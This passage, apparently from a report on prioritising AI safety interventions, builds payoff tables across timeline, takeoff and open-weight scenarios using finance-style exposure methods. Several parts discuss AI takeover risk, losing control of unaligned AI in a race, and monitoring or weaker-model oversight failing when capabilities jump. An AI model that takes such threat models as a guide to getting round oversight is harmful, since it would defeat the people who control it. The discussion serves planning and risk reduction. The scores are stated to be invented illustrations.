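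Some exposure is indirect. Barbiero, Sheremirov and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Wars on the Income Statement*, calculated three kinds of tariff exposure for American listed companies: through their own imports, through suppliers that import, and through foreign tariffs on their exports. A company that imports nothing can still pay more for parts if its suppliers import them. Similarly, a planner who looked only at the EU AI Act's legislative timetable would have missed the delays at the bodies that write its technical standards.

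The same study shows why exposure should not be treated as damage. Barbiero and colleagues found that tariffs on the average exposed firm's inputs in 2025 cut its sales and its variable costs by about 1 percentage point each, while profit margins and investment did not change. They think firms passed the costs on in higher prices and sold less. A safety team can adapt too, for example by publishing a short guide when there is no longer time for a full standard. The sum of shares times shocks gives the loss if nobody changes their plans, so it will overstate the loss for a flexible team.

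### Stress tests

In a stress test, the analyst describes a bad scenario in detail and works out what would happen to each firm in it. The Federal Reserve (2026) does this for large American banks, using their data and models to project losses and revenue over nine quarters under a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve projected that the 32 banks would lose about $708 billion in total. Their main capital ratio, which compares their own funds with their risk-weighted assets and must be at least 4.5%, would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recover to 12.7%.

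A stress test usually contains a composition measure. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), banks lose 1.5% of their ordinary American mortgages but 17.1% of their credit card loans. Total loan losses range from 0.7% at Charles Schwab to 20.7% at Synchrony, largely because the banks make different types of loans. Losses also vary within a single type, because the loans themselves differ. Losses on business loans range from 3.4% at one bank to 48.5% at another.

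CRISK, a measure of banks' exposure to climate policy, is closer to a formula. Jung, Engle and Berner (2021), in *CRISK*, asked how much capital a bank would lack after a sudden move away from fossil fuels. They represented this by a 50% fall, over six months, in a portfolio that holds coal and energy shares and bets against the wider market. A fall that large matches the worst 1% of the portfolio's past six-month returns. The shortfall is:

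CRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − θ)^β

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, k is the capital it must hold as a fraction of debt plus equity (8%), θ is the size of the fall (50%), and β is the exposure of the bank's share price to the portfolio. An invented bank might have $900 billion of debt, shares worth $100 billion and a β of 0.5. Without the shock, the formula gives 72 − 92 = −20, which means a capital surplus of $20 billion. With the shock, the value of the shares falls to about $71 billion, and the bank is about $7 billion short of the capital it must hold. The climate shock accounts for the $27 billion difference.

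By this last measure, the effect on the four largest American banks at the end of 2020 was about $260 billion, or 28% of their equity. The result depends heavily on how bad the scenario is. When Jung and colleagues used the worst 5% of past outcomes instead of the worst 1%, the peak effect fell to $140 billion, and with the median outcome it was $10 billion. Similarly, a claim that an intervention "fails under short timelines" means little unless the length of the timeline is given in months.

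CRISK can't be fully applied to interventions, because its β comes from regressing share prices on the portfolio, and interventions have no share price. But Jung and colleagues also calculated each bank's climate exposure from its loans, by averaging the exposures of the industries it lends to, weighted by loan size. They found that the two measures moved closely together, and suggest that analysts could use loans to estimate exposure for a bank that has no share price. This is encouraging for interventions, although Jung and colleagues could check their loan-based figures against listed banks and a funder has nothing comparable.

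A stress test of government expertise might assume that critical systems arrive in 24 months, that open-weight models are three months behind and that no new law passes. Hiring takes nine months and security clearance another six, so the experts have nine months to be useful before the systems arrive. If the systems arrive in 18 months instead, the timeline is a quarter shorter, but the useful period falls by two thirds, to three months. Such an exercise takes an afternoon and needs no share prices. The funder needs a probability for the scenario only when weighing it against other scenarios.

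The Federal Reserve can base its credit card loss rates on records from past recessions. The funder has no comparable evidence, because nobody has records of how evaluators or ministries perform as AI overtakes human experts. Parts of the scenario do have precedents, such as how long governments take to hire and how long laws take to pass. The funder should use those where possible and rely on judgement for the rest.

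### Exposures drift, and interventions can change AI's course

Even a good estimate of exposure goes out of date. Jung and colleagues found that banks' climate exposure was about zero in the early 2000s, rose sharply from 2019 and peaked in 2020. Banks began to change the price and size of their loans to high-carbon industries only in early 2020, a year after those industries' own exposure had started to rise.

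An intervention's exposure also changes over time, sometimes because the intervention makes progress. Once the law that needs five years has spent three in parliament, it needs only two more, so a two-year timeline is no longer too short.

The harder problem is that a safety intervention may change the variable it is exposed to. Chen and colleagues could treat inflation and industrial output as outside forces acting on stocks because an ordinary firm does not cause a recession, though they accepted that nothing in an economy is strictly independent of the rest. But a treaty that slows AI development is meant to lengthen timelines. If such treaties worked, a researcher looking back would find treaties and long timelines together, and might wrongly conclude that treaties only succeed when timelines are long anyway.

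Importers switch to products with lower tariffs. To keep this switching from affecting their measure, Barbiero and colleagues calculated average tariff rates using each product's share of trade before the tariffs rose. A planner can similarly define each scenario as the course AI would take without the intervention, and count any change in that course as a separate benefit. Suppose the planner thinks a ten-year timeline would be 20 points better for the world than a two-year one, and that a treaty would raise the chance of the ten-year timeline by 10 percentage points. The treaty's effect on the timeline is then worth 2 points. The planner has to add these points separately, because scores that take each timeline as given leave out this effect.

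### Which methods to use

Composition and stress tests carry over best. Both start from facts about the intervention that a planner can find out, such as who has to cooperate and how long each step takes, and neither needs a price. They also work well together, since a list of inputs shows where problems could arise and a detailed scenario shows whether the steps still fit in the time available. Regression on past returns is useful only as an analogy. It illustrates that an intervention can have a different exposure to each variable and that part of its success is unrelated to how AI develops, but it can't measure those exposures or that part.

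Event studies and text measures are most useful as checks. Barbiero and colleagues built their exposure measures from trade records and then tested them. The more exposed firms' shares fell further around tariff announcements, and their managers sounded more negative in earnings calls. A funder could test its estimates against an expert panel's scores and its grantees' answers. If the calculation makes a project look safe but the people running it say a two-year timeline would ruin it, the funder has probably left out an input.

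## Scoring interventions scenario by scenario

A planner can fill in a payoff table by listing the conditions each intervention needs to work, identifying which of them each scenario would remove, and only then choosing a number. A planner who starts with the number may just be scoring how much they like the intervention, and others can't check their reasoning.

The two-column table above varied only timelines. The four scenarios here vary takeoff speed and how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Suppose that in all four, AI can do all AI research two years from now. AI then takes five more years to get far beyond human experts in the *gradual* scenarios, and a few months in the *fast* ones. Open-weight models are two years behind the best closed models in the *closed* scenarios, and three months behind in the *open* ones.

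The funder can choose from five interventions. Government evaluation capacity (A) means staff and computers for testing AI models. Broad legislation (B) puts safety duties on everyone who develops or sells powerful AI. Misuse filters (C) block dangerous requests to hosted models, which a company runs on its own computers. Hardening infrastructure (D) makes power grids, hospitals and widely used software harder to attack. Ready-to-use safety measures (E) are tools, such as monitoring software, that the leading companies have tested in advance and can switch on at once.

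| Intervention | Time needed | Access to developers | Control of weights | State cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Government evaluation capacity | 1–2 years | For unreleased models | No | One government |
| B. Broad legislation | 5 years | For enforcement | In part | One parliament |
| C. Misuse filters on hosted models | Weeks | Yes | Yes | None |
| D. Hardening infrastructure | Several years | No | No | Some public money |
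| E. Ready-to-use safety measures | Preparation before the takeoff | Yes | Yes | None |

A fast takeoff hurts legislation most because legislation takes time. Misuse filters depend on the developer controlling the weights, so they fail when models are open-weight. A scenario can also raise an intervention's score. For example, hardening a hospital's computers is worth more when attackers have models without filters, so the planner should also ask how much harm there is to prevent in each scenario.

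### Finding out what a proposal needs

The needs of real proposals are harder to list, because the people who write them often leave them unstated. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked them out for five American proposals:

- OpenAI's approach to frontier risk (2023), which mostly describes the company's own internal controls.
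- *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), in which the AI Now Institute and two other campaign groups asked the government to enforce existing laws and make companies prove that they comply.
- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which 24 scholars proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences.
- SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.
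- A framework from four US senators (2024), under which a federal body would license models after checking whether they could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

For each proposal, the researchers asked why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, then looked at how the answers fit together. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether the people named in the proposal can use the tools it gives them. For example, SB-1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, so it depended on there being enough capable auditors. Comparing "how" with "why" and "what" shows whether the tools would achieve the aim. The "why" also shows which risks the proposal's writers think matter and who they think should be in charge.

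| Assumption | Proposals that make it |
|---|---|
| Safety and risk management standards are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 |
| Companies' disclosures about AI development are useful | 5 |
| Government has the staff for technical tasks | 4 |
| Outside auditors exist and can do the work | 4 |
| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | 4 |
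| Identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm is effective | 4 |
| Incident reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing the theft or leak of models is effective | 3 |

The proposals had more in common on staff and procedures than on technical methods. Only two or three relied on each of the following: preventing theft, labelling AI-generated content, tracing harms back to an AI system, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

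Two assumptions each appeared in only one proposal. OpenAI's plan had more safeguards for deploying a model than for developing it, and so assumed that deployment is the best stage to manage risk. That assumption fails if a fast takeoff happens before any release. SB-1047 assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely, which is false for open-weight models.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that policymakers invest in the shared assumptions, because this helps several proposals at once and keeps options open. This is good advice for assumptions that could hold in every scenario, such as a government having technical staff. But if a shared assumption fails, several proposals can fail with it. For example, if a fast takeoff leaves no time to train auditors, four of the five proposals get weaker at once.

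The counts also depend on which five proposals the researchers chose, and a proposal that doesn't mention an assumption doesn't necessarily reject it. The biggest gap for our purposes is when to govern, which the researchers left out because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. Anyone using this method to score scenarios therefore has to add how long each step takes.

### Where the scores can come from

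A list of needs shows whether a score should rise or fall between scenarios, but not by how much. The obvious way to get a number is to ask experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that outside audits before release would be.

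These percentages measure agreement, not the amount of harm prevented. A measure that every expert thinks would help a little could score higher than one that half of them think would prevent a disaster. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies implemented it well and a capable regulator supervised them. A fast takeoff could make all three assumptions false, so the answers are most informative about the gradual scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the measures' practical effect, and some participants wanted more specific scenarios.

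Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave experts two scenarios in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants estimated how much harm 24 AI risks would do over five years, first if organisations and governments carried on as now and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, fell from 21.5% to about 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers or states.

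But both of these scenarios describe what people do about AI, not how AI develops, so they belong in the rows of a payoff table. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which mitigations work. The fall of about ten points is therefore the value of an unspecified bundle of measures, and we can't divide it among interventions A to E. It does give a rough check on size, because a planner who thinks one modest programme would achieve more than the whole bundle should be able to explain why.

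#### Conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend asking conditional questions about how likely an outcome is if someone takes the action and how likely it is if nobody does. The difference between the two answers is the action's score.

The best example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that AI capability,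 the median forecast fell to 0.4% if companies had to keep the weights of their best models closed and protect the models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the forecast, or about nine tenths.

This is close to what a payoff table needs: a named package scored in a named scenario. The package includes closed weights, so its score doesn't apply to the open scenarios. DNA screening alone would still work there, but the 0.4% figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from screening.

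The same participants were badly wrong about AI progress. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. They misjudged which scenario we are in, but the experts might still be right about what happens within it. Evidence on that is mixed too. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters had overestimated how well the novices would do, and superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. A planner should therefore ask both superforecasters and specialists.

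*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a more basic objection. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events happened in the past, but nobody knows which past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe, so they choose by intuition. This matters less when comparing interventions within one scenario. If a forecaster overestimates the risk threefold both with and without each intervention, every score in that scenario's column is three times too high, but the interventions rank in the same order.

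Averaging an intervention's scores across scenarios can mislead, because more is at stake in some scenarios than in others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid until 2030, and 2% if it is slow. An intervention that removes a tenth of the risk in either case would lower it by 1 percentage point if progress is rapid but only 0.2 if it is slow. Scores should therefore measure the amount of harm prevented rather than the percentage, or the table will undervalue work on the more dangerous scenarios.

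#### Games and written scenarios

Simulation games are better than numerical forecasts at showing how people would behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. No team delayed deploying its system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Players often stole one another's models or research secrets. When states agreed to cooperate, the agreement sometimes collapsed because of deception.

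A planner could use this to lower the score of any intervention that relies on a company choosing to wait. But the 43 games shouldn't be turned into a probability. The players were mostly young, well-off and well-educated people from Europe and North America, and three facilitators of similar age and background designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that the game models start-ups and open models poorly, so it is of little use for the open scenarios.

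A planner who can't gather players for a game can write out a scenario instead. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing any proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and repeatedly asking what happens next. When the group did this for a pause agreed between the United States and China, it noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist, so it added an urgent programme to develop that technology earlier in the story. In a payoff table, the treaty would need a lower score unless someone also funded verification.

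The AI Futures Project also gives the example of liability, which makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company's AI is speeding up its research by a factor of 50, the company doesn't know whether the AI is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and give up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice. The group accepts that liability might still help against malicious use, or as one part of a larger package. So liability could score close to zero in a fast race and much higher in a gradual scenario where courts have time to act.

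A written scenario tests only one cell of the table, and a vivid story can mislead its writers as well as its readers. The group addresses this by writing several scenarios. CFG, for example, kept twenty policy options after testing them against all five of its scenarios. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute combined scenarios with forecasts at a workshop. They described four possible worlds in 2030 and used the judgement of forecasters and subject experts to look for the most useful actions.

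#### Asking a language model

Language models can score many more proposals than a panel can. But *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that scores from commercial models vary with the model and the wording of the prompt, and that the value judgements behind them are rarely visible. The paper's own tool uses published scoring rules, but it measures how strongly a proposal emphasises aims such as national security or competition, not whether the proposal would work. A law could score highly for safety because it discusses safety often. A language model would be more useful for drafting the list of needs, which a person can check against the proposal.

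### A worked table

The scores below are invented and use the same scale as the two-column table.

| Intervention | Gradual-closed | Gradual-open | Fast-closed | Fast-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Government evaluation capacity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B. Broad legislation | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| C. Misuse filters on hosted models | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| D. Hardening infrastructure | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| E. Ready-to-use safety measures | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

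The misuse filters are an example of how to derive a score. They score 8 when nearly everyone who wants a powerful model has to use a hosted one. If 75% of misuse moves to open-weight models once these are only three months behind, the filters can act on only the remaining 25%, so they score 25% of 8, which is 2. The 75% should include people who switch because a filter blocked them. Takeoff speed makes no difference to C in this example. A fast takeoff puts more harm at stake but gives companies less time to update their filters, and the scores are based on the assumption that these two effects cancel out.

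The other rows follow from the needs in the same way. Evaluators lose a point in a fast takeoff because governments have less time to act on the evaluators' findings. Legislation takes five years, which is soon enough in the gradual scenarios, but in the fast ones only a few early provisions help. Hardening helps most in the gradual-open scenario, where attackers have unfiltered models and defenders have time to prepare.

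Ready-to-use safety measures add little in a gradual takeoff, because companies have time to develop their own. They help most in the fast-closed scenario, where there is no time to develop anything and a few companies run all the most dangerous systems.

#### Means and exposures

If the four scenarios are equally likely, each intervention's mean is the sum of its scores divided by four. To measure exposure, code each scenario with two numbers. T is +1 if takeoff is fast and −1 if it is gradual, and O is +1 if the scenario is open and −1 if it is closed. Each score is then approximately:

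score ≈ mean + (takeoff exposure × T) + (openness exposure × O)

The takeoff exposure is half the difference between the average score in the fast scenarios and the average in the gradual ones. For legislation, the fast average is 1 and the gradual average is 8, so the exposure is half of −7, or −3.5. Moving from gradual to fast changes T by two, so legislation's average score falls by 7 points. The openness exposure is calculated the same way.

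| Intervention | Mean | Takeoff exposure | Openness exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Government evaluation capacity | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B. Broad legislation | 4.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| C. Misuse filters on hosted models | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| D. Hardening infrastructure | 5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| E. Ready-to-use safety measures | 5.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

Ready-to-use measures have the highest mean score, but they are the worst of the five interventions in the gradual-closed scenario, with a regret of 6. The best intervention is B, D or E depending on the scenario, so better forecasts can be valuable.

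The average scores are close enough that changing one input can change the ranking. If 50% of misuse moved to open-weight models instead of 75%, misuse filters would score 4 in the open scenarios and average 6, the highest of any intervention. The planner should therefore put more effort into finding evidence on how much misuse moves to open-weight models than into finding evidence that would change a score by a tenth of a point.

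#### What the two exposures miss

Moving from closed to open raises E's score by 1 point if takeoff is gradual, because smaller developers who use open-weight models can copy the leading companies' measures. If takeoff is fast, the move lowers the score by 4 points, because many people are soon running powerful models without those measures. E's openness exposure of −0.75 doesn't show this difference, because it reflects only the average change, a drop of 1.5 points.

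When the effect of one variable depends on another, statisticians call this an interaction. To calculate it, add the scores for gradual-closed and fast-open, subtract the scores for gradual-open and fast-closed, and divide by four. For E, this is (3 + 6 − 4 − 10) ÷ 4, or −1.25. The full formula adds a term for it:

score = mean + (takeoff exposure × T) + (openness exposure × O) + (interaction × T × O)

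Without the interaction term at the end, the formula gives E a score of 5.75 + 2.25 + 0.75 = 8.75 in the fast-closed scenario. Because T is +1 and O is −1 in that scenario, the interaction adds 1.25, which gives the correct score of 10. In the fast-open scenario, the formula gives 7.25 without the interaction, which lowers the score to the correct 6.

Legislation and hardening have smaller interactions, of +0.5 and −0.5, and the other two interventions have none. With only four scenarios, reading the table is easier than using the formula. Exposures become more useful as the table grows, but the planner should still check whether they reproduce the original scores.

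### How scoring goes wrong

A panel can agree because its members share a worldview. Uuk and colleagues ended up with a narrower panel than they invited, because industry made up 17.2% of the people invited but only 7.9% of those who answered. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. So if a panel barely disagrees, the organiser may have invited too narrow a group.

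To find out, the organiser can ask outsiders to score the same cells without seeing the panel's numbers. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions set the pace of change might give legislation a 5 in both fast scenarios, because they expect AI's effects to spread slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Legislation's mean score would then rise from 4.5 to 6.5, moving it from last place to first. The panel and the outsider would know they disagree about how soon a fast takeoff affects the world outside the laboratory, and could look for evidence on that.

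Scoring each intervention separately can also hide that some depend on each other. Suppose the 9 and 7 for legislation were given on the assumption that government evaluators will check whether companies comply. Without the evaluators, legislation might score only 4 and 3 in the gradual scenarios, and its mean would fall to 2.25. Other interventions overlap. Filters and hardened infrastructure may both prevent the same cyberattack, so adding their scores would count the benefit twice. Narayanan and colleagues also point out that several policies may rely on the same auditors and overload them.

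To catch this, the planner can score each intervention once on its own and once with the others in place. If the two scores differ widely, the combination needs its own row. Uuk and colleagues tried something similar by asking experts to choose the best set of ten measures. Prohibiting high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher in these sets than on its own, while giving researchers access to models ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues warn that these shifts may only reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

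Optimistic assumptions about what people will do are harder to see, because they look like ordinary steps in the plan. The score of 10 for ready-to-use safety measures is right only if a racing company will switch them on. If the chance of that is only 50%, the score falls to 5 in the fast-closed scenario and 3 in the fast-open one. The mean drops from 5.75 to 3.75, and the intervention goes from first place to last.

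The AI Futures Project suggests checking whether each actor in a written scenario is already doing what best serves its interests. If a company gives up its lead for no stated reason, the intervention's score is probably too high. One reader objected that political leaders often act on pride or impulse, so incentives are a poor guide to what they will do. The group allows such exceptions as long as the writer gives the reason.

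For E, the reason could be that the measures take little time to adopt. A company is much more likely to switch on a monitoring tool if doing so takes an hour rather than a month. A funder who wants the 10 to be realistic should therefore pay to make the measures faster to use, as well as to develop them.

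## Interventions that depend on timelines and takeoff speed

In the worked table, a fast takeoff lowers broad legislation by 7 points on average and raises ready-to-use safety measures by 4.5. To predict how another intervention would fare, a planner needs to know why time matters to it. The intervention may consist of steps that must happen in order, rely on a workforce or budget that grows year by year, or start only after a warning. For many interventions, more than one of these reasons applies.

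### Steps that have to happen in order

Money speeds up some work much more than other work. Suppose a laboratory wants to test a monitoring tool on 600 kinds of misbehaviour, and one engineer can test 100 a year. Six engineers would finish in a year. Suppose the laboratory also wants three theoretical results, each of which takes two years and builds on the one before. The third result would take about six years even with more theorists. If critical systems arrive in two years, extra money could get the tool tested in time, but the theoretical work would still be unfinished.

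In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared this kind of work to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. He was less certain of this effect than of the others in his essay, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Political work often takes longer. Forethought gives the example of backing candidates for state office, who need years to rise to more powerful positions. Teaching school pupils about AI safety also takes years to have an effect, since they still have to train and find jobs.

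Building a safety field in China is more valuable if timelines are longer, because the field has more time to grow and a Chinese company is more likely to be in the lead when it matters. Suppose the field is 10% complete by 2027 and 50% complete by 2035, and China's chance of leading is 10% in 2027 and 30% in 2035. Multiplying completeness by the chance of leading gives 0.01 for 2027 and 0.15 for 2035, so the work would be worth fifteen times as much on the longer timeline.

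The deadline for all of this work falls during or at the end of the takeoff, so the length of the takeoff matters as well as the timeline. The five-year law can therefore score 9 in the gradual-closed scenario, where the takeoff ends seven years from now.

### People and money that grow

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would reach 2.4 to 7.5 times their current level by the end of 2035, and 6 to 69 times by the end of 2045. The top of the 2045 range is hard to believe, since growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade. Movements can also collapse or lose sight of their aims.

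Ord thought in 2014 that an hour spent building the movement could produce a hundred hours of work later, while an hour of research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much as an hour spent later, because the researcher might choose the wrong problem. He recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into growth, training and choosing a direction. He relied on a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That decade is now over. If critical systems are a year or two away, a new recruit has little time to recruit anyone else.

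Funders face the same problem, because they can invest their money and spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder whose only aim is to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder divides its spending between safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest of its capital. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

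| How hard AI safety is | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

In the model, a harder problem makes faster spending better if AGI is expected by 2030, but slower spending better if it is expected later. This is probably because the model assumes that the first efforts add little to the chance of success, and that later ones add much more until returns fall again. A funder with decades to wait can save until it has enough to reach the stage where money helps most.

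Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, had recommended about that rate once the median date for AGI was within a few decades, and no spending while AGI was very unlikely within the decade. It may have recommended less spending partly because it also counted money left over after AGI as useful. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027, so even the 2030 column may allow too much time for investments to grow.

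### Responses that need a warning

Takeoff speed matters most for plans that begin when the danger becomes visible. If a ministry intends to draft emergency powers after the first serious incident, the takeoff has to last long enough for it to draft and use them. Forethought points out that in a slower takeoff, institutions may also have help from AI systems that are about as capable as people and still under control. It expects the extra time to help most with dangers that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as pandemics, and less with the gradual corruption of people's values, which fewer people would recognise as a problem.

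Cook and Corlouer used a model to estimate how much advance warning of AGI would help funders. If funders learned that AGI was six months away and could spend 10% of their money in that time, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money spent, it rose by 56%. The possibility of a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand, so it is not a reason to delay preparing. The funders in the model recognise the warning when it comes, which real funders may not.

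Using weaker models to oversee stronger ones also becomes less useful when capabilities jump, because the weaker model may no longer be able to evaluate the stronger one's work.

Researchers still disagree about how long a takeoff would last. Epoch AI argues that after AI has automated AI research, limits on how much research can happen in parallel could slow the takeoff or even prevent it. A million automated researchers may be no faster than a thousand if each experiment depends on the result of the last. The need to work in sequence, which makes safety theory slow, could therefore slow AI development too. But automated researchers might get better at choosing experiments much faster than people can.

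### Measures that are ready at any time

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to design an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company could put its safety measures in place quickly whenever they became necessary. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI might plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrated on measures that fit existing ways of training and running models, such as monitoring, restricting access and training models to refuse harmful requests. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

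The approach sets no limit on how fast AI can improve, but it assumes that AI's general abilities won't make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If AI improves ten times faster than today because AI systems do much of the AI research, the company can still test its measures on each new model, as long as AI speeds up safety research as well. Shah and colleagues expect AI to accelerate both kinds of research at roughly similar rates in the near term, but find later rates hard to predict. But if a single step takes AI from a chatbot to a system that can do every human job, the company has no intermediate model on which to test its measures, and has probably missed some major problem.

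Shah and colleagues also assume that developers will keep building AI with roughly the current approach, which uses large amounts of computing power and data for learning and search. If progress with this approach stalls, many of the measures become less useful, but they are also less needed. If a new approach replaces it, many of the plans no longer apply. Their evidence that the current approach will continue only covers the period to about 2030.

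Even an anytime measure can be worth less on longer timelines. A monitoring tool built for today's models is ready if critical systems arrive next year, but by 2040 developers may have stopped building the kind of AI it can monitor. Forethought likewise thinks detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines. Funders of ready-made measures should budget for updating them.

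### Separating the two variables

Some interventions depend on timelines but hardly at all on takeoff speed, and for others the reverse is true. The timeline is the time until AI can do all AI research. These invented scores use the takeoff lengths given earlier, a few months for a fast takeoff and five years for a gradual one.

| Intervention | 2 years, fast | 2 years, gradual | 10 years, fast | 10 years, gradual |
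|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing junior politicians | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A pause rule agreed in advance | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The politicians need eight years to reach powerful offices. On the two-year timeline, even a gradual takeoff ends seven years from now, so they reach office a year too late. On the ten-year timeline, they are in office before the takeoff begins, whatever its speed.

The pause rule commits companies to stop for three months as soon as AI can do all AI research. Companies need a year to agree on the rule, so it is ready on both timelines. It helps much more in a fast takeoff, because a gradual one leaves years to negotiate a pause even without the rule.

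Bostrom (2026) argues for this kind of timing, judging by the interests of existing people rather than possible future generations. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, in which case the 8 would be far too high.

The pause rule has a timeline exposure of zero, but a new timeline forecast can still change its expected value because timelines and takeoff speed are linked. In the invented probabilities given earlier, the chance of a fast takeoff is 80% on a two-year timeline and 20% on a ten-year one. The rule's expected value is therefore 6.8 on the short timeline (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) and 3.2 on the long one.

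### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's January 2026 note compares leverage, meaning how much good the same person or sum of money could do, across three timelines. In each, AI fully automates AI research by the end of a specified year. The comparison leaves aside how likely each timeline is.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project, but possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
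| Takeoff | Fast, driven mostly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| The world beforehand | Little use of AI by governments or by industries other than software, and no binding treaty | A decade's experience with AI at least as good as today's | AI deeply integrated into the economy |
| AI safety community | Rich, but with too little time to spend the money well | More time to build organisations and train people | Two more decades of learning and saving, but perhaps few good uses for the money |

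Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future. The first is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without an AI takeover. The second is to make that future better, for example by preventing a group of people from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI does not take over. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is therefore worth less if the resulting future is likely to be a dictatorship, and a plan for better government is worth less if AI will probably take over first.

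This is why Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice on takeover risk. It expects a better future on a 2035 timeline than on a short one, but thinks skilled people who can start now could probably reduce the risk enough on short timelines to outweigh that difference. It is less convinced that funders could, and suggests they plan for a timeline closer to 2035. A slower takeoff might then let them pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research, which they could add much faster than human staff.

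Forethought tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more, such as 2045, for work on improving a future without a takeover. It thinks a takeover is less likely then, because society will have spent more on safety and learned more, and takeoff will probably be slower. But today's models gain a deep understanding of human values from human writing, while a later kind of AI might learn mainly by competing to win and be much harder to align. Forethought was also unsure whether people could improve the future more on long timelines, since they would understand the problems better but probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

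### The calculation behind it

To compare how good the future would be without an AI takeover, Forethought assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a "near-best" future. Getting one requires four things:

- Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything.
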